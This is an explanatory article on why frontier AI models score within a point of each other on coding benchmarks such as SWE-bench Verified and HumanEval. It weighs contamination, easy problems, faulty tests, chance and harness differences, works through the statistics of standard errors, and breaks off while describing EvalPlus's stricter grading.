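# What Similar Coding Scores Show About Frontier AI Models: Contamination, Easy Problems or Equal Ability

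## What is a coding score, and why might two models' scores be close?

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming problems with an automatic way of grading the answers. A company that releases an AI model usually runs it on several benchmarks and publishes its coding score on each, which is the percentage of problems it solved. Frontier models, the most capable available at a given time, often score within a point or two of each other on the best-known coding benchmarks. They may be about equally good at programming, but their scores can also be close for several other reasons. Telling these explanations apart takes some knowledge of how the scores are produced.

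### From one short function to a whole codebase

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. Each problem gives the model the first line of a function and a brief description of what it should do. In one of the easiest, the function `incr_list` should add 1 to every number in a list, so that [1, 2, 3] becomes [2, 3, 4]. The model can complete it with one line, `return [i + 1 for i in l]`. Nobody reads the code to grade it. Instead, a program runs the function on a handful of inputs, 7.7 per problem on average, and counts the problem as solved only if every output is correct.

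A model's answers vary from run to run because the software that generates them picks each piece of text partly at random. Chen and colleagues therefore generated 200 answers to each problem. Codex, the early OpenAI model they were testing, had a 0.9 probability of solving `incr_list`, 0.17 for a problem about adding up certain odd numbers in a list, and 0.005 for one about decoding a scrambled string. The main score usually reported is pass@1, the share of problems a model solves at the first attempt. On a test of just these three problems, Codex's expected pass@1 would be the average of their probabilities, about 36%. On all 164 problems in the full test, its pass@1 was 28.8%.

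The more general measure, pass@k, gives credit if at least one of k attempts succeeds. If c out of n answers to a problem are correct, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k answers, drawn at random from the n, are all wrong. Averaging over the problems gives the score. With k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, the plain success rate. With 100 attempts per problem Codex went from 28.8% to 70.2%, so a score means little until one knows how many attempts lie behind it.

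*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced a second set of small problems at almost the same time. The set, called Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), contains 974 Python exercises that paid crowdworkers wrote and that a beginner should be able to solve. A typical description is one sentence long, and the median solution has five lines. One exercise is to check whether a number is one less than twice its reverse. Its three tests require the answer to be true for 73 (the reverse is 37, and twice 37 is 74) and false for 70 and 23. A model solves it by comparing the number `n` with `2*int(str(n)[::-1])-1`. In MBPP, the model's prompt includes all three tests, and its code is then graded on those same tests.

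Professional programmers, by contrast, mostly change existing software, and the hard part may be finding the right place to change. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark built from such work. On GitHub, a website where programmers develop software together, users file "issues", which are bug reports or requests for new features. A developer answers with a "pull request", a proposed change to the code. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the accepted ones that resolved an issue, changed the project's tests and made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 problems.

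For each task, the model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, which averages about 438,000 lines in 3,010 files. In one task, a user of the algebra library SymPy reports that calling the function `kernS` on the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)` causes a crash, because the function uses a variable before giving it a value. The model has to find the function, work out how the crash arises and edit the code. The grading software then runs hidden tests. One checks that `kernS` now returns the right expression for the user's example, and others check that whatever worked before still works. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

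The gold patch is the change human developers originally made to fix the issue. It can be tiny. For example, Django, a toolkit for building websites, accepted usernames that ended in a line break. The gold patch for this bug replaces `$` with `\Z` on two lines of one file, because in Python `$` also matches just before a final line break, while `\Z` matches only at the very end of the text. Across SWE-bench, the average gold patch adds or removes about 33 lines. Any change that passes the hidden tests counts, even if it differs from the gold patch.

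That last condition can cause correct solutions to fail. One SWE-bench problem came from a complaint that a setting in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, had no effect. Its hidden test required a warning in exact words that appear nowhere in the complaint, so a good programmer could fix the bug and still fail the test. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench problems, with three developers assigned to each. They looked for vague descriptions and for tests that would reject valid solutions, and a serious objection from one of the three was enough to exclude a problem. The review excluded 68.3% of the sample. OpenAI chose 500 of the remaining problems for SWE-bench Verified. The reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 196 of them and more than an hour for only 45.

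### What else goes into the number

A model cannot search files or run commands by itself. It works inside a harness, the software that gives it prompts and tools during a test and sets its time limits and number of attempts. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by the research group Epoch AI about its own runs, shows how many choices this involves. Epoch's prompt tells the model not to alter the tests. The model gets a command line, two editing tools and a limit on how much text it may process, but no internet access. The later history of each project is deleted because it contains the human fix. Epoch also leaves out 16 problems that do not run reliably on its machines, so its scores are based on 484 problems.

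A coding score depends on the harness used to run the model as well as on the model itself. When Epoch upgraded its harness in February 2026, scores rose significantly. An older comparison showed a larger difference. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the problems in a 300-problem subset of SWE-bench with an early harness and 28.3% with the best one.

A score can also reflect contamination, the presence in a model's training data of benchmark problems, their solutions or close variants of either. Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval by hand because they had trained Codex on a large part of GitHub, which already held solutions to many published exercises. But they then published HumanEval so that others could use it, which meant its problems could enter later models' training data. SWE-bench's issues and gold patches were on GitHub before the benchmark existed. Developers try to filter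 such material out, though Anthropic concedes in its documentation for Claude Opus 4.6 that "decontamination is not an exact science". In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gave contamination as one of its two reasons for abandoning that benchmark.

### Five models within one point

By spring 2026, five companies had reported nearly the same score on SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic reported 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) gives 80.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) gives 80.0% for GPT-5.2. Two Chinese models scored 80.2% each: Kimi K2.6, according to Kimi's release notes, and M2.5, according to MiniMax's announcement. The test has 500 problems, so the highest and lowest scores differ by about four problems.

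The five scores come from different experiments. Anthropic averaged over 25 runs and Kimi over ten, while Google's figure is for a single attempt. Kimi used its own harness and took the rival scores in its comparison table from the rivals' reports. Anthropic also tried a different prompt, with a paragraph telling the model to use its tools as much as possible, ideally more than a hundred times, and to write its own tests first. This raised the score to 81.4%, a gain equal to about two-thirds of the gap between the highest and lowest of the five scores.

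The same models are further apart on some other tests. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 command-line tasks. Google DeepMind lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 68.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 at 65.4% and GPT-5.2 at 54.0%, all run in the same harness, the software around the model. GPT-5.2 reaches 62.2% in OpenAI's own harness, so the harness explains part of its deficit. Even with that higher score, GPT-5.2 is more than six points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, although all three models are within a point of each other on another coding benchmark.

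Newer models have since scored well above 80%. Steel.dev's *SWE-bench Verified leaderboard*, a third-party collection of published scores, lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 87.6% and Claude Mythos at 93.9%. Morph, a vendor of AI coding tools, listed Anthropic's Fable 5 at 95.0% on 1 September 2026. The test therefore has no absolute limit near 80%, where the five earlier models scored.

There are fewer scores to compare for the models of autumn 2026, because OpenAI has stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and Anthropic published no SWE-bench score for Claude Opus 5. The closest equivalent to the spring cluster is a pair of scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where Morph lists Opus 5 at 89.1%, 0.4 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks, so one task is worth 1.1 points, more than that gap. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Claude Fable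 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra took the top two places on Epoch's general index of capabilities in November. But a high overall rank doesn't necessarily mean a model is good at coding. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked Astra first on their 206 professional tasks but judged it bad at software engineering.

### Five explanations

Suppose two models score 80.8% and 80.0%. What could be going on?

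Two models with close scores may be about equally able. This is the simplest explanation, and if it is right, the gap should stay small on new problems, on harder ones and under better tests. Even then, the models may be equal only in their totals. In one experiment by Jimenez and colleagues, Claude 2 solved 110 problems and a much smaller specialised model solved 91, but Claude 2 solved only 42% of the problems that the smaller model solved. Two models can reach similar totals by solving different problems, so a customer whose work resembles only part of the test would not find them interchangeable.

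The other explanations allow for a real difference in ability that the test doesn't show. Compression means the models' scores are closer together than they would be on a good test.

Contamination can bring two models' scores close together in two ways. If both models learned the same solutions in training, both get those problems right, and the problems no longer separate them. Or the weaker model may have seen more of the test and so caught up with the stronger one. The remedy in either case is to test on new problems, first published after the models' training data was collected. Jimenez and colleagues had this in mind from the start, since GitHub users post new issues every day. A gap hidden by contamination should appear on new problems of the same difficulty. But if the stronger model has seen more of the test, contamination exaggerates its lead, and new problems will narrow the gap.

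Easy problems bring models' scores closer together even if none of the problems leaked into the training data. When most models solve nearly every problem in a test, the differences between their scores disappear, which is called the ceiling effect. A milder form can occur at scores well below 100% if the test consists mainly of problems that every strong model solves and a few that none does. New problems of the same difficulty would not help distinguish the models, but harder ones would, provided that the models have had the same exposure to them as to the old ones.

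Scores can also be close because some tasks are broken, meaning that their descriptions or hidden tests reject correct solutions or accept incomplete ones. Two models of unequal ability will both fail a test that rejects every reasonable answer, and both pass one that is too lax. Repairing these tasks can therefore move scores up or down. Austin and colleagues edited part of MBPP by hand, and the success rate on 100 problems that they ran in both versions rose from 63% to 79%. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added tests to HumanEval, which cut pass@1 by up to 19.3%. A repair changes the gap between two models only if it moves one score more than the other.

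Finally, the scores may be close because of chance or differences in harness. With a few hundred problems and answers that vary from run to run, a better model can score lower by chance, and an elaborate harness can make up for a weaker model. These effects can favor either model, so they may hide a gap, create one or reverse the order. Reducing them takes more problems, more runs and the same harness for every model, not just new problems. The SWE-bench website has a "Bash Only" ranking that runs every model in one simple harness. Its team ran the then current models this way in February 2026, and Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed results that the labs had not reported themselves. In Epoch AI's common harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 79% and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, scores 77%, but in Anthropic's own figures Opus 4.5 is ahead by a tenth of a percentage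 point.

The table sets out what each explanation, taken alone, predicts for two models with close scores.

| Why the scores are close | Fresh problems of equal difficulty | Harder problems of equal exposure | Same problems with repaired tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ability | Gap stays small | Gap stays small | Gap stays small |
| Contamination | Scores fall and a hidden gap opens | Gap stays small as long as both models know the solutions | Little change, except where only a memorised fix could pass the old tests |
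| Easy problems | Gap stays small | Gap widens | Little change |
| Faulty tests | Gap widens if the new tests are sound | Gap widens if the new tests are sound | Scores shift and the gap widens |
| Chance or harness | Gap moves either way | Gap moves either way | Gap moves either way if the models run again |

Real experiments are harder to interpret than these predictions suggest, because fresh problems may be harder than the old ones. Both scores would then fall even if neither model had seen the old problems, so a fall in the scores is weak evidence of contamination. A change in the gap between the scores is more informative, but only if difficulty and test quality have stayed the same.

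Several of these explanations can also be true at once. In an invented example, two models take a test of 500 problems. Both solve 350 easy problems and fail 80 broken ones. Of the remaining 70, both solve 20 whose solutions they saw in training. The last 50 depend on ability, and the better model solves 35 of them (70%) while the other solves 30 (60%). Their scores on the whole test are 81.0% and 80.0%, so a ten-point difference in ability produces a one-point difference in score. Fixing only one of the causes would not restore the full difference. For example, replacing the 20 leaked problems with new ones of the same difficulty as the last 50 would raise the gap from 1.0 to only 1.4 points, because the easy and broken problems would remain.

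## How big must a difference between two scores be to mean anything?

The five SWE-bench Verified scores from spring 2026 lie within 0.8 points of each other. Judging such a gap requires knowing how much a score can vary by chance.

### The error in a single score

The problems in a benchmark are a sample. SWE-bench could have included other issues from the same projects, and every model would have scored a little higher or lower. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore treats the problems as random draws from a much larger pool. A model would solve some share p of that pool, and its score on n problems is an estimate of p.

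Count each solved problem as 1 and each failure as 0, so that the average is p. A success lies 1 − p above the average and happens with probability p. A failure lies p below it and happens with probability 1 − p. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is therefore

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

The variances of independent problems add up, so the number of solved problems has variance np(1 − p). Dividing that number by n to get a score divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error:

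SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

For a model that scores 90% on HumanEval's 164 problems, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/164), or 2.3 points. Chance errors stay within 1.96 standard errors about 95% of the time, so the 95% range is about plus or minus 4.6 points. For a model that scores 80% on SWE-bench Verified, the standard error is 1.8 points and the 95% range is plus or minus 3.5 points. The spring gap of 0.8 points is less than half a standard error.

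Even 1.8 points is probably too low, because the formula assumes that the problems are independent. Willison counted 231 Django problems among the 500, and a model that is good at Django will tend to solve many of them. Miller gives a correction for such clusters, which tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage.

### Comparing two models problem by problem

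If two models took separate tests, the standard error of the gap between their scores would be √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or 2.5 points for two models near 80% on 500 problems. But they normally take the same test, so an easy set of problems raises both scores. A paired comparison accounts for this by counting only the problems that exactly one of the two models solves, since problems that both solve or both fail cannot affect the gap.

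Suppose models A and B take HumanEval. A alone solves nine problems, B alone solves four, and the two get the same result on the other 151. A leads by five problems, or 3.0 percentage points. If the models were equally able, each of the 13 problems where they differ would be like a coin toss. The chance of nine or more heads in 13 tosses is 1,093/8,192, or 0.133. Luck could equally have favored B, so the chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction is twice that, about 0.27. This is the p-value, which researchers usually want below 0.05 before they call a difference significant.

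A statistically significant difference on one set of tasks may not carry over to another. Luu's *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7* compares GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 newly written tasks. GPT-5.5 did better on 57 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 on 22, and they tied on 34. If each model were equally likely to do better on each task where they didn't tie, a split this uneven would occur about once in 10,000 tries. Luu still gives the result little weight, because hardly any of the tasks resemble the work Luu uses coding models for.

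### A tie does not show that two models are equal

In the HumanEval example, a p-value of 0.27 means that chance could easily explain A's lead, but it doesn't mean that A and B are equally good. When two models disagree on a share d of n problems and the gap between their scores is small, the standard error of the gap is about √(d/n). Here d is 13/164, so the standard error is about 2.2 points and the 95% range for A's lead is about −1 to +7 points. This means A could be anywhere from one point worse than B to seven points better.

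To show that two models are equal for practical purposes, a tester has to choose a margin in advance, say two points, and then find that the whole range lies inside it. With 164 problems and this much disagreement, the range extends about four points either way even if the scores are identical, so it cannot fit inside a two-point margin.

Ehrenberg (2026), in *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion*, reports a three-way tie on Senior SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark that grades the quality of the code as well as whether it works. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved 33 of 95 tasks (34.7%). But all three solved only 13 of the same tasks, and together they solved 55. These counts imply that two of the models disagree on 28 tasks on average, so the standard error of the gap between their scores is about 5.6 points. One model could be ten points better than another and still tie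 with it. Ehrenberg calls the tie a coincidence, and Opus 5 came out clearly ahead when the graders ignored code quality.

### How many problems would be enough?

For a gap g to equal two standard errors, g must be 2√(d/n), so the test needs

n = 4d/g²

problems. If two models disagree on 5% of problems, a one-point gap requires 4 × 0.05/0.01², or 2,000. The models would then disagree on 100 problems and split them 60 to 40. That is four times the size of SWE-bench Verified and twelve times that of HumanEval.

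| Share of problems on which the models disagree | Problems needed for a 1-point gap | For a 2-point gap | For a 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,000 | 500 | 80 |
| 10% | 4,000 | 1,000 | 160 |
| 16% | 6,400 | 1,600 | 256 |

These numbers are on the low side. If the true gap is one point, the measured gap will fall below one point about half the time, so a test with 2,000 problems has only about a 50% chance of detecting it. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 3,900 problems. In Miller's example, an 80% chance of detecting a three-point gap takes 969 problems, assuming the differences vary about as much as those between two models that disagree on 11% of problems.

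*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports paired comparisons between more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks. The standard error of the gap between two models' scores was usually about as large as the standard error of one model's score. For two models near 80%, this implies that they disagree on about 16% of problems (the bottom row of the table), rather than 5%. Part of that disagreement comes from the models' own inconsistency, and testers can reduce that part by running the test again.

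### Which problems, and which run

The same model can solve a problem in one run and fail it in the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much this changes scores on SWE-bench Verified. They ran each combination of three models, two harnesses and two randomness settings ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. Within each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

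One of the two settings was "temperature 0", at which a model should always choose the likeliest next token, or piece of text. The scores still varied because rounding and parallel processing in the computers introduce tiny differences that can grow. In two attempts at one Django problem, a model wrote the same first 93 tokens before the wording diverged slightly. One attempt went on to search a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

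So a score contains two chance errors, one from the choice of problems and one from how the model happens to perform on a run. Miller separates them. If a tester runs every problem K times and averages, the variance of the score is

(V_problems + V_runs/K)/n,

where V_problems is the variance in the model's chance of success from problem to problem, and V_runs is the average variance between attempts at the same problem. More runs shrink only the second term. More problems shrink both.

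If a model scores about 50% on a test of 48 problems by always solving the same half and always failing the rest, its score never changes between runs. Its standard error is still √(0.25/48), or 7.2 points, all from the choice of problems, which is the largest it can be at that score. If the model's chances of solving each problem are spread evenly between 0 and 1, V_problems is 1/12 and V_runs is 1/6. After five runs, the choice of problems contributes 4.2 points and the runs contribute 2.6, for a combined standard error of 4.9, so publishing only the 2.6 understates the error by almost half.

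Several leaderboards report error figures that cover variation between runs but not the choice of tasks. SWE-rebench, which uses recent GitHub issues, gives a standard error from five runs, and the "confidence intervals" on Princeton's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* are the lowest and highest runs. In June 2026 DeepSWE listed Claude Opus 4.8 at 58%, plus or minus 2, from four runs. Epoch AI notes that this interval describes variation between runs. The choice of 113 tasks could add a standard error of up to 4.6 points. Wang criticises the creators of Terminal-Bench for also leaving out the choice of tasks. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark of web programming, explicitly warns that its error figures don't account for the choice of its 32 applications.

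Many runs can also make a small test look more precise than it is. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) is based on 640 scored runs, but these cover only ten tasks, each attempted by eight combinations of model and harness. Claude Fable 5.1 led with 38.8%, and that score could have a standard error of up to 15 points because of the choice of tasks.

Variation between runs is the right measure for deciding which model does better on those exact problems. Someone who wants to use the model on other code also needs the error that comes from testing on a limited sample of problems.

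Repeated runs are still worth doing. Wang found that variation between runs usually accounts for most of the error in comparisons between two models, since the same problems tend to be hard for similar models. For two models near 50% on HumanEval, the smallest significant gap falls from 8 points with one run each to between 2 and 4 with many. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a two-point difference on SWE-bench Verified typically takes nine runs of each model, and a one-point difference takes 36. These run counts account only for the error from runs, and they are based on models much weaker than frontier models, whose scores may vary less.

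Google's score in the spring cluster came from a single attempt. If Gemini 3.1 Pro's score varies by the 1.5 points typical in the experiment, the fact that it trails Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.2 points does not show which model is better.

### The same model in a different harness

Using more problems or more runs cannot remove a difference caused by test conditions. Bjarnason and colleagues found an extreme case when they tested two models on SWE-bench Verified in two harnesses. In their own minimal harness, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the problems and DeepSWE-preview, a model unrelated to the DeepSWE benchmark, solved 31.4%. In R2E-Gym, the scores were 34.9% and 34.4%, so the gap shrank from 32 points to half a point. DeepSWE-preview's developers had trained it in R2E-Gym, so that harness suited it far better than it suited Devstral-2.

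The effects are smaller for frontier models but can be large enough to reverse a ranking. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), compares developers' figures with runs in a common harness, Terminus-2, which gives the model a command line and no other tools. SWE-Bench Pro is a harder successor to SWE-bench, with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. CAIS also ran OpenAI's models in Codex, OpenAI's own harness.

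| Model | Developer's figure | Terminus-2 | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 50.5% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 38.3% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.4% | 37.4% | 52.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | 56.7% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.6% | 51.4% | – |

GPT-5.4 leads Opus 4.6 by 4.3 points in the developers' figures, but Opus 4.6 leads by 6.2 points in the common harness. The standard error of either gap is about 1.8 points by Wang's rule of thumb, so both leads are significant, and chance is unlikely to explain the reversal. Codex accounts for a good part of it, but GPT-5.4 still scored three points lower in Codex than OpenAI had reported. Some of that remaining difference might be due to chance, or to CAIS having blocked ways of looking up the original fixes.

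Claude Opus 4.6, MiniMax M2.5 and GPT-5.2, in the spring cluster on SWE-bench Verified, are within 0.8 points of each other in their developers' reports. All three score lower on a common harness, with 75.6%, 75.8% and 72.8% respectively in the February 2026 "Bash Only" results that Willison published. GPT-5.2 falls the most, and the spread grows to 3.0 points. That is only about one and a half standard errors, so it is weak evidence that GPT-5.2 is worse.

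A score from a common harness also depends on how well the model works with that harness's tools. A customer who will use GPT-5.4 in Codex has good reason to care about the Codex score. Willison points out that running every model with the same prompt makes the comparison fair but leaves out the quality of each company's own harness.

Scores also depend on the computers used to run the test. In Anthropic's internal experiments, described in *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 were 6 points higher with the most generous machine resources than with the least generous. The makers of Terminal-Bench have since used the same method to set the time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which frontier models rarely reach.

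Most frontier models also have an effort setting, which controls how much they reason before they act. Luu gives Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 54% on DeepSWE at extra-high effort, and the June leaderboard had it at 58% at maximum effort, though the test may have changed in between. Reporting only the highest score across settings can inflate the result even when the setting makes no real difference. If a model is equally good at five effort settings and each score has a chance error of 1.5 points, the highest of the five will on average be about 1.7 points too high. In a note to its model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI states that the scores "are the maximum at any effort".

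### The disputed scores of September 2026

In early September 2026, four companies released new models and published their scores on DeepSWE. Meta reported 75.4% for Muse Spark 1.3, OpenAI 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra, Google 73.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic 67.4% for Claude Fable 5.1. Taken at face value, these scores suggest that Meta's model was the best at coding and Anthropic's was far behind.

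Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, argues that the DeepSWE scores that companies compare do not come from a single experiment. Google and Meta ran their own models and took their rivals' scores from the public leaderboard. OpenAI's figure for Fable 5.1 is identical to Anthropic's. Marie does not object to reusing published scores, but a company may tune the setup for its new model while its rivals' scores come from older or less favorable runs. The public leaderboard runs every model in the same harness, but Meta's result was not on it as of 4 September, according to Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026).

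Companies can report very different scores for the same model. On the AutomationBench benchmark, Anthropic scored Claude Opus 5 at 26.9% and Meta scored it at 50.3%. Marie reasonably concludes that the two companies must have used different versions, tools, limits or scoring rules.

Even if the companies had tested their models under identical conditions, the order at the top of DeepSWE would still be uncertain. Meta leads OpenAI by 1.3 points, about one and a half of the 113 tasks, but the standard error of a single run at that level is 4.1 points. Anthropic's eight-point deficit is almost two standard errors by Wang's rule for single runs. Averaging over several runs could make it significant, but only if all four companies had tested their models in the same way.

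The close scores also don't show that the leading models are equally capable. Gemini 3.8 Flash is within half a point of GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, but OpenAI's table for Terminal-Bench 4.0 lists Flash at 19.1% and Astra at 57.9%.

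## Are the standard Python tasks too easy to separate strong models?

A large difference in ability may produce a score gap of only a point or two if nearly every problem is easy for both models. The size of this ceiling effect depends on how hard the problems are for the models.

### How much an easy test shrinks a gap

The simplest model of the effect comes from the statistics of school exams. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each problem a difficulty b, both on the same scale, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

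P = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b)).

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. Each further unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e, about 2.7.

Suppose one model has an ability of 3 and another has an ability of 4.

| Difficulty of the problems | Score at ability 3 | Score at ability 4 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
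| 0 | 95.3% | 98.2% | 2.9 points |
| 2 | 73.1% | 88.1% | 15.0 points |
| 3.5 | 37.8% | 62.2% | 24.5 points |
| 7 | 1.8% | 4.7% | 2.9 points |

The second model is one unit better in every row, but its lead is about 3 points on easy problems and more than 24 on problems near the two models' level. In the last row, the test is so hard that both models fail almost every problem, so their scores are close again. This is called a floor effect.

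These numbers follow from the slope of the curve, which is P(1 − P) at a success rate of P. A model that improves by a tenth of a unit gains about 2.5 percentage points if it starts at 50%, half a point if it starts at 95% and a tenth of a point if it starts at 99%.

Easy tests also need more problems to separate two models. Assuming chance affects these two models independently, the gap between them would equal two standard errors on a test with about 290 problems of difficulty 0, more than HumanEval's 164, but only about 31 of difficulty 3.5.

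Real tests mix problems of different difficulties, so the overall gap between two models is a weighted average of their gaps at each difficulty. If nine-tenths of the problems have difficulty 0 and one-tenth have difficulty 3.5, the two models are 5.1 points apart, and almost half of that gap comes from the hard tenth. This calculation uses one number for each model's ability, but real models may be good at different things. In that case, harder problems can change the models' order as well as the gap.

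### What HumanEval and MBPP ask for

HumanEval and MBPP tasks require only very short programs. *The Fault in our Stars* (Siddiq, Dristi and colleagues, 2024) found that HumanEval's reference solutions average 54 tokens, with a maximum of 240. The paper classed both benchmarks as coding exercises. HumanEval's solutions need only Python's standard library, and MBPP's need only the language's built-in features.

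In *PythonSaga*, Yadav, Beniwal and Singh (2024) asked five postgraduate computer science students to rate all 164 HumanEval problems and 164 randomly chosen MBPP problems as easy, medium or hard, and to name the one concept that mattered most for solving each. The students had at least three years of experience with Python and competitive programming, and they worked without internet access or a time limit.

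By majority vote, five students rated 84.8% of the HumanEval problems easy, 14.6% medium and one problem (0.6%) hard. They rated 89.6% of the MBPP problems easy, 10.4% medium and none hard. The ratings are subjective, and all five students agreed on only about two-fifths of the problems in each set, though in most other cases only one disagreed.

The range of concepts was narrow too. Five of the 38 concepts on the list accounted for 72.1% of HumanEval and 77.3% of MBPP: mathematics, control flow, basic data structures, variables and data types, and built-in functions. Fourteen concepts appeared in neither test, including trees, graphs, linked lists and object-oriented programming, which is how programmers organise most large Python projects. A model could be much better than another at all fourteen without scoring higher on either test.

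Still, problems that people find easy can separate models. Codex solved only 28.8% of HumanEval in 2021, when the problems were just as short and simple. Whether a test is too easy depends on the ability of the models that take it, so the ratings matter mainly because they show how little room the test had for models to improve.

### What SWE-bench Verified asks for

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from real software projects, but most are small. OpenAI asked its annotators how long a developer would need to decide on a solution and write it. Brand and Denain (2025) report in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, that the annotators put 39% of the tasks at under 15 minutes, 52% at 15 minutes to an hour, and 8% at one to four hours. They expected only three to take longer. The gold patches change an average of five lines in the shortest group, 14 in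 the next and 50 in the one-to-four-hour group.

These estimates may be too low. Brand and Denain cite a small trial by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, in which engineers worked on six of the tasks. Four were estimated to take less than 15 minutes, and took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Six tasks are too few to correct the estimates for the other 494, and the engineers may not have known the projects well. The ranking of the tasks is probably more reliable than the estimated times, since it fits the size of the gold patches.

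The check for faulty problems made the benchmark easier. Of the 1,699 tasks OpenAI reviewed, about 22%, or roughly 377, had estimates of over an hour. OpenAI kept as many of the longer tasks as it could, but only 45 of those over an hour were included in the final set. That is about 12% of the long tasks, compared with about 37% of the short ones, probably because a bigger change gives more opportunities for a vague description or a test that rejects valid solutions. The average gold patch also shrank, from about 33 lines in the original SWE-bench to about 17 in the sample that METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) took from the Verified version.

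Brand and Denain also point out that 87% of the tasks are bug fixes and only 9% are feature requests. They conclude that the benchmark mainly measures whether a model can navigate a Python project and fix small, clearly described problems. A frontier model that can do much more has few chances to show it on these tasks.

### HumanEval scores from 2021 to 2026

HumanEval went from hard to nearly solved in about three years. Codex scored 28.8% in 2021. CodeSOTA, a website that tracks benchmark records, lists GPT-4o at 90.2% in May 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 93.7% in October 2024 and Kimi K2 at 94.5% in September 2025. The record rose by 61 points in the first three years and by four in the next sixteen months.

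Models kept getting better at programming after 2024. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. By September 2026, Vals AI, a company that runs AI models on benchmarks, reported a score of 97.0% for Claude Opus 5. The harnesses were different and contamination may have contributed to the rise, but a model that already scored 90% on HumanEval clearly still had much room to improve on harder tasks.

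The latest frontier scores are for HumanEval+, which has the same 164 problems as HumanEval but many more tests. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave eight models five attempts at each problem. Scores ranged from 90.7% for OpenAI's o3-pro to 95.2% for Claude Opus 5, with GPT-6 Astra at 94.8%. The 95% intervals for the highest and lowest scores overlap.

Repeated attempts show that little of HumanEval+ is still informative. GPT-6 Astra solved 155 of the 164 problems every time. Its average score implies that it succeeded in only 2 of its 45 attempts at the other nine, either because they are hard or because their tests are faulty. Even a perfect model could beat it by only about five points.

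Li and colleagues also gave the eight models 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or handling an insurance claim. A model has to ask the customer for missing information, follow company policy and update the right records. Scores ranged from 19.3% to 66.5%. GPT-5.4 scored 46 points higher than o3-pro, but only 3.2 points higher on HumanEval+.

The logistic model can show whether a ceiling effect is enough to explain this. If every problem within each test were equally hard, GPT-5.4's 46-point lead on the business tasks would correspond to about 2.1 units of ability. Since GPT-5.4 scored 93.9% on HumanEval+, o3-pro should then have scored about 66%, but it scored 90.7%. Part of the explanation may be that most HumanEval+ problems are so easy for both models that even a big difference in ability hardly affects their scores. But the business tasks also require different skills,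 and o3-pro may be much worse at those while being nearly as good at writing short functions. The comparison therefore can't show how far apart the two models are at coding.

### Stricter grading of the same problems

Stricter grading can get more information from an easy test. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* did this in 2023 with EvalPlus, the software that produced HumanEval+. ChatGPT looked at each problem's reference solution and wrote inputs likely to expose mistakes. A program then generated many more by making small changes to these inputs, such as adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list. A model's code had to match the reference solution's output on every input. This raised the average number of tests per problem from fewer than ten to 764.

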